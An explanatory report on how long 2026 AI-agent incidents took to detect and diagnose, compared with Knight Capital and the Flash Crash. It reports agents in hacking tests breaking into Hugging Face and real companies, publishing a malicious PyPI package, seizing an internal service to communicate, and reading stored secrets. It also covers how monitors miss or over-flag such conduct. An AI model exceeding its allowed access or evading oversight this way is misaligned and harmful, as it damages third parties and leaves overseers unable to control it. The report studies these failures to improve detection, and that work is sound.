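| Incident | When the agents acted | When the operator found out | Who found it, and how | When the affected party heard |
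|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | After the discovery in August |
| Three incidents with other Claude models | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic contacted all three organisations on 27 July |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI, after an alert about other activity | 20 July, though Hugging Face had already noticed |
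| AISI's hacking test | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI, after a security alert | GitHub heard before AISI published on 4 August |

The longest delay before discovery was about seven months and the shortest was at most three days. All three organisations had kept the records they needed, so the delay depended mostly on what prompted them to check those records.

Two other incidents that year also took months to emerge. An agent's action on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June was discovered in August, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. At least ten days of that delay came after the discovery, so better monitoring wouldn't have shortened that part. A test incident in May involving Google's Gemini wasn't confirmed until September.

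The law doesn't always require a prompt report either. According to The Next Web, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but only once a model is on the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never on the market.

### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw their agents misbehaving three times before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's technical report describes each occasion:

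| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The report describes no response | 46 |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep (a search for ways into other machines) | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | 14 |
| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory, the internal software service, stopped working | Found that agents had taken over the service, and rebuilt it | 6 |

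The responders on 27 June worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call still advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before, and on 29 June they ran their own plugins on it, apparently for the first time. Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have kept them from running the plugins, and perhaps prevented the outage a week later.

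ExploitGym asks each agent to hack a particular program, and Artifactory wasn't one of those programs. But anyone who saw hacking during a run could assume it was part of the test, which may be why the staff on call weren't more worried.

OpenAI reacted more strongly to the outage. It took Artifactory offline, removed a password that many agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. This closed the route the agents had used but didn't address their tendency to look for such routes. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board.

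OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of the message board at this point, or of how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had seen an agent using a board in May, and responders had identified one in June. The report doesn't say whom they told, but it acknowledges that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognising it can require several specialist teams. So a security responder may have seen a software flaw, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models behave as intended, would have seen a model learning to break rules.

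OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents on 19 July. The alert that eventually led it to the Hugging Face break-in came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began shutting down the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of the company's stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

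### Break-ins that the victims missed

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs of hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Another company, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

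In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its invented target. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

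When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that Opus 4.7 had also deleted some records. A company can easily lose a few records or have its data copied without any interruption to its work. PyPI's security systems did remove the malicious package automatically, but they could do this without anyone at PyPI learning that it had come from an AI company's test.

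In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complains that the earliest of these incidents went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic calls its search proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained. But the letter is probably right about the systems Anthropic had at the time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had automated reviewers check only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

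Sampling works badly when incidents are this rare. If Anthropic had checked a random 1% of those 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six break-ins. It would have needed to check about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance.

The July search was incomplete too, because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR's investigation. In one, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could not complete the task. It tried to abort, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. Anthropic could have found the faulty test in January if it had routinely checked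 for repeated attempts to quit, which are fairly easy to search for.

According to The Record, three competing developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, each said that their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests and attacked outside networks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The company typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations. It says that the first public disclosure came on 30 July, and The Record reports that by mid-August Irregular still hadn't given a total for these incidents.

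After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had a specific question to check against its old records, and it had its first answers within a day. This is some of the best evidence that organisations can learn from one another's agent failures.

### The quick explanation and the later one

Anthropic was less successful at quickly explaining why the models had behaved this way. On 30 July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had believed that the real systems were part of an exercise. Anthropic later said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

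By then it had restarted the runs from chosen points, with the evidence in front of the model changed. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. The experiment tested both parts of that:

| What Anthropic added | How often Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A domain record showing an established business | 67% |
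| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the model's operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining actions in the banner version only read information, such as public pages. Permission evidently affected Opus 4.7's behavior much more than whether the company was real. This suggests an easy precaution, which Anthropic has since adopted. The prompt should state which systems the model may attack, and it should forbid internet use rather than state that there is no internet.

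The same precaution might be less effective with Mythos 5. When Anthropic made it clearer to that model that its environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic searched the model's training data for an explanation and found no single cause.

### How the UK institute caught its own incident

In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most were part of one agent's sustained effort, which included the attack on a GitHub project described in the previous section. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

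On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the test began reading the agent's activity, and they found malicious code the agent had proposed on GitHub. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Over the following hours and days, it checked all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert review. Anthropic dates AISI's public report to 4 August, a week after the alert and ten days after the first unsanctioned action.

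The small number of AISI runs made the incidents much easier to find. About one in 12 runs contained an unsanctioned action, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first search. Someone who carefully read 31 of AISI's runs, picked at random, would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

The alert also reached a team that knew what the agents were meant to be doing and could see at once that changing a real project's code wasn't part of it. AISI stopped the tests before working out the extent of the problem. A month earlier, OpenAI's responders had traced an alert to a test and left the test running.

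AISI admits that it had no system for monitoring the test in real time. Its general security system raised the alarm only after agents had been acting on the internet for up to three days. An alert maintainer of the GitHub project limited the damage by refusing the malicious code. The maintainer didn't need to know that the code came from a government test to do this, but AISI needed its own records to discover what else the agents had tried.

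### Having models read everything

All three organisations now want to monitor agents while they work, and Anthropic and OpenAI are using other models to do much of the monitoring. OpenAI aims to cover every task in which a model has access to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Staff who are paged are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

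Anthropic has used machine review to look for past incidents. When it found the January incident, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic says the review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

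That is a reassuring result, and people couldn't have produced it by reading. But somebody has to check what the reviewing model flags, and most of the flags may be wrong. Suppose a monitor had read the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, caught all six break-ins and wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs:

- One per cent of 141,000 innocent runs is 1,410 false alarms.
- With the six real cases, people would have 1,416 alerts to check, and only one in 236 would be real.
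- At 20 minutes each, checking them would take 472 hours, or almost 12 weeks of full-time work for one person.

Twenty minutes is optimistic, since the affected runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. To fit the checking into one 40-hour week, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one run in 1,200. Even at that rate, Claude would have wrongly flagged nearly 7,700 of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed in the larger search, and one person would need more than a year to check them.

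Hacking tests make false alarms more likely because the agents are supposed to attack something. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate attacks in its tests. A useful monitor has to distinguish the targets each test allows from those it doesn't. Most company agents don't hack as part of their work, so a monitor should detect it more easily when one does.

OpenAI's "auto-review" system uses a second model to check any tool call that needs special permission, and the model can then block the call or ask the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But OpenAI already knew that these runs contained dangerous actions, and it doesn't report how often the system flags harmless ones. OpenAI also says that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the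 high-risk answers that the ExploitGym test requires. Since those safeguards would flag an agent for doing the test as intended, their flags alone wouldn't show staff when an agent had left the test.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' chains of thought would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That might have been enough time to prevent the break-in. But OpenAI's staff already knew six days before the breach that agents had taken over Artifactory. A page would have helped only if the people who got it had taken it more seriously than the earlier alerts.

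Anthropic tested several of its monitors on its own incidents, with mixed results. It says its new live monitors catch the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude Fable 5 for hacking would have blocked all three of the main incidents, but they would interfere with a test designed to measure hacking. The reviewer built into Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. A newer set of monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they followed the model in treating its surroundings as simulated. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake when it adopted the attackers' point of view while helping to investigate the July break-in.

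A monitor that blocks actions can respond without waiting for a person, which helps when agents act as quickly as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts somebody. A false alarm therefore also stops legitimate work, and longer runs are more likely to trigger one. Opus 4.7 had taken more than 1,800 actions before it found the real company. If a monitor wrongly blocked one action in 10,000, independently each time, it would end nearly one in five harmless runs of 2,000 actions.

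People who see many false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and human reviewers check the tasks they flag. By spring 2026, it was producing tasks faster than people could check the flagged ones. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems. Anthropic says reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. It is now making flags harder to dismiss.

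OpenAI has a rule with a similar purpose, which requires staff to pause an activity unless they can rule out a problem. The rule would probably have changed the decision on 27 June, when the responders had already confirmed that the alarm was real.

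## Two trading failures at machine speed: Knight Capital and the Flash Crash

Financial firms had to deal with fast automated failures well before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, a system at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders, and its staff had no rule like OpenAI's for when to switch it off. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour.

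Both failures left detailed records and measurable financial losses. At Knight, one program acted extremely fast, while in the Flash Crash many traders and their programs reacted to one another. Comparing the two helps show whether speed or the number of actors makes a failure hard to explain.

### The server that Knight missed

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, explained the failure in its order against the company, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The program at fault was a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to different trading venues. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time, it had to count the shares as it bought them and stop after the tenth purchase.

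The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The move had broken it, so if anything had switched Power Peg on, it would have kept buying after the tenth purchase.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, where the flag still switched on Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

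On 1 August, 212 customer orders set off the old code. In about 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

### The emails and the failed repair

Knight had a warning before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Trading opened at 9:30, so anyone who understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to act. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Even if they had, the name of a function the company had stopped using nine years earlier might not have meant much to them.

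Senior staff did notice enormous positions building up when trading began. The positions were in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from.

Knight's attempted repair made things worse. The fault was on the one server that hadn't received the new code, but Knight removed that code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started up on those too. Removing it was a reasonable guess, since the new code was the latest change and going back to the previous version is often the quickest fix. OpenAI fixed a problem with GPT-4o this way in 2025.

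### Why the cause could be stated so exactly

The SEC could trace the failure to a single server. Knight owned the router, wrote the code and knew what its technicians had installed, so investigators didn't need to match its records with another company's to find the fault. Power Peg was also fixed code that responded to the flag the same way each time, and a programmer could read it and see why.

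Comparisons between servers also provided good evidence. The seven updated servers had handled their orders correctly, while the eighth had not. Staff then unintentionally tested the cause by removing the new code from those seven, and the fault appeared there too. Few of the AI failures described earlier have a diagnosis this well supported.

Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

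The orders went out that morning because one server never received the new code, but the SEC's order also describes safeguards that could have prevented or limited the loss. A second technician could have checked the installation. Knight could have retested Power Peg in 2005, treated the emails as alerts, or compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the orders whatever their cause.

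Knight had missed an earlier chance to add such safeguards. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". A precise diagnosis may even encourage this mistake by making a narrow repair look complete.

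### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The Flash Crash began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each contract was worth roughly $50,000. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (2017), a study of the trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, includes its main passages.

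| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | In an already nervous market, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the value of its shares |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | High-frequency traders and others bought at first, but prices fell rapidly; the program sold about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of offers to buy remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day; the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds |
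| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and E-mini prices steadied and then began to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | E-minis were nearly back to their earlier price |

The investor's program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If other traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If alarm then doubled the trading, it would try to sell 9,000. But trading can double without twice as many people wanting to own the contracts, since nervous traders may just be passing them on.

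Regulators published a preliminary report twelve days after the crash. It drew on records of more than 19 billion traded shares and the best available prices for over 7,800 securities, at each exchange, for every millisecond of the day. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), which quotes these figures, still found the 151-page report "not very illuminating".

The final report followed on 1 October, nearly five months after the crash. Exchanges and brokers kept separate records at the time, and the SEC has since written that combining such records was slow, complex and prone to error. The final report gave only the staffs' findings, and the two commissions expressed no view on them.

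The report also didn't name the seller. CNNMoney (2010) noted that many reports had identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager. The company had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading E-minis that day and hadn't meant to disrupt the market.

### Who caused the Flash Crash?

On the day the report came out, CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, played down the large sale in a statement. The order made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest. More than half of it went through while prices were rising.

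These figures are consistent with the regulators' figures. If the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, it sold about 53% of the order later, during the recovery. So the two sides largely agreed on what the seller had done but disagreed on how much it mattered.

The 1.3% figure probably makes the order look too small, because the day's total counts a contract again every time it changes hands. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who buy and sell all day without building up large positions never held more than 6,000 contracts combined during the four days studied. Nearly all of the 75,000 contracts therefore had to go to buyers willing to keep them for longer, and there were very few of those by 2:45.

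The 5% figure is harder to dismiss, because other sellers accounted for more than 95% of the selling in the worst minutes, though some of them may have been reacting to the large sale. CME Group had a stake in how the fall was explained, since it started in CME's market, but it was right that one order can't account for all the selling.

Many people suspected high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold contracts only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records that identified the account on each side of every trade. They classified each account by its trading on the previous three days, so its behaviour during the crash couldn't affect its label. Then they compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. During the crash, this relationship stayed the same for high-frequency traders but changed for slower intermediaries.

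This is good evidence that high-frequency traders didn't suddenly change their behaviour, but their normal behaviour could still have done harm in an abnormal market. On the days before the crash, prices tended to rise in the second after these traders bought, which suggests that they were trading just ahead of slower participants. Trading this way might cost the slower participants little on a quiet day but a good deal more when almost everyone wants to sell.

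In the abstract of their 2014 draft, the same four economists wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the 2017 abstract, they reported the unchanged trading pattern and made no claim about cause. Their work also can't independently confirm the regulators' account, which was based partly on an early version of it.

Other researchers considered different causes. One group found unusual patterns of buying and selling in the hours before the large order, which suggests that the market was already fragile. Another argued that the normal link between the prices of E-minis and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. The data company Nanex claimed that the large seller had never submitted orders designed to trade immediately, but a later study of that seller's orders found that about half were designed to do so. Researchers could settle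 this dispute from records because it concerned one trader's actions.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors and the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. They alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not how far prices would have fallen without him.

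The charges also showed a limit of the trading data. Kirilenko and colleagues had used a very detailed record of completed trades, which doesn't include the orders a spoofer cancels. To find those, an investigator also needs a record of orders.

### A log for the whole stock market

Regulators had by then ordered a fuller log, the consolidated audit trail (CAT). It records each order from when a customer places it, through any routing, change or cancellation, to the final trade. In a comment letter on the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the campaign group Better Markets calls the Flash Crash the impetus for the CAT. The SEC had probably been considering the idea already, since it published its proposal only 20 days after the crash.

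According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which Better Markets was answering, the agency adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was fully in place in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

It has cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated the running costs at about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. One reason was the amount of trading. The plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and by 2024 the system was taking in 154 trillion events.

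Regulators have since been cutting back the Consolidated Audit Trail. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports that the SEC approved cost cuts in September 2025, months after an appeals court struck down a funding model for the system. The SEC approved a new funding model in March 2026 and further savings later that month. The 2026 budget is about $156 million. In April the SEC asked for public comments to support its review of the whole system. CAT LLC's *Request for Exemption from Certain Provisions of the National Market System Plan* (2026) shows that the system's operator was still seeking permission in August to recover some of the cost of building it.

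SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, called the review "long-overdue" in its *Concept Release on CAT and Other Audit Trails and Data Sources* (2026), while Better Markets asked the SEC not to dismantle the system any further.

Some of the cuts limit what investigators could learn from the log. According to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026), the savings approved in March include deleting records more than three years old. A case like Sarao's, brought almost five years after the event, would come too late to use those records. The SEC has also let the exchanges remove customers' names, addresses and years of birth, partly to protect privacy. Regulators can still find out who placed an order, but only from another source.

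The CAT also doesn't cover the market where the Flash Crash began. It covers shares and listed options, while E-minis are futures contracts. If a similar crash happened again, regulators could trace its effects through the stock market much more easily, but they would still need the futures exchange's records to examine the large sale and any spoofing in E-minis.

### Speed and interaction

Investigators could explain Knight's failure even though its router made about 1,500 trades a second. By comparison, the agent actions that Hugging Face recovered from the busiest day of the 2026 break-in averaged one every 11 seconds. Knight's speed made the failure expensive, because the staff couldn't find the fault before the losses became enormous. But the investigators could take as long as they needed afterwards, and the millions of trades all came from the same few lines of code.

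The Flash Crash suggests that interaction is the greater obstacle to explanation, since people were still arguing about the cause years later despite excellent records. But two cases can't prove this, and these two differ in other ways. Knight's program was broken, while the large seller's program followed its owner's instructions, so its code had no fault for investigators to find.

Investigators of the Flash Crash also asked what many actors did together, which is much harder to explain than what one actor did, even if that actor started it. It is easy to explain why the seller's program sold 75,000 contracts in the Flash Crash, but it would be hard to explain exactly why 37 stocks moved by more than 10% during Knight's failure. Knight's trades made up over half the volume in each of those stocks, but other traders were responding to those trades.

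Knight's failure is also easier to replay than the Flash Crash. An engineer could copy Knight's eighth server, send it an order with the flag switched on and watch the fault happen. Nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 without the large sale, because the other traders would have to react as they would have that day. Researchers can simulate those traders, but the result depends on the behaviour they assume.

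Stopping a failure may require much less knowledge than explaining it. The exchange's five-second pause was automatic, and E-mini prices steadied as soon as it ended. CME Group credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing supports that, though prices might have steadied anyway. Knight's router had no automatic pause, and its staff kept it connected to the market while they looked for the cause.

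### Where AI agents differ

A single AI agent is harder to diagnose than Knight's router. A programmer could read Power Peg's code and see that the counting step was gone, but nobody can read a language model's behaviour from its billions of numbers in the same way. Knight could also have removed the danger by deleting the old code, whereas OpenAI had no such code to delete when its models kept mentioning goblins.

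An agent may also behave differently from one run to the next, whereas a single test of Power Peg in 2005 would have exposed its fault. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5's run, the model repeated its attack in most of the reruns but not all. An investigator therefore needs many reruns to measure how often a failure happens. If an agent failed in 1% of runs, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs.

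A group of agents may be easier to understand than a market, though. Regulators could see what each trader bought and sold but had no running record of why. The roughly 1,200 agents that communicated during OpenAI's test left messages and written reasoning that investigators could check against the agents' actions. OpenAI had transcripts for nearly all of these agents.

That second advantage would disappear if the agents belonged to different companies. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent negotiates with agents run by twenty suppliers, several of them raise their prices in response to one another, and the shop badly overpays. Each company would have its own agent's log and perhaps the agent's reasoning, but none would have every agent's records. An investigator would have to persuade competitors to hand over their private records, and would then have to match them up, much as the regulators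 had to in 2010.
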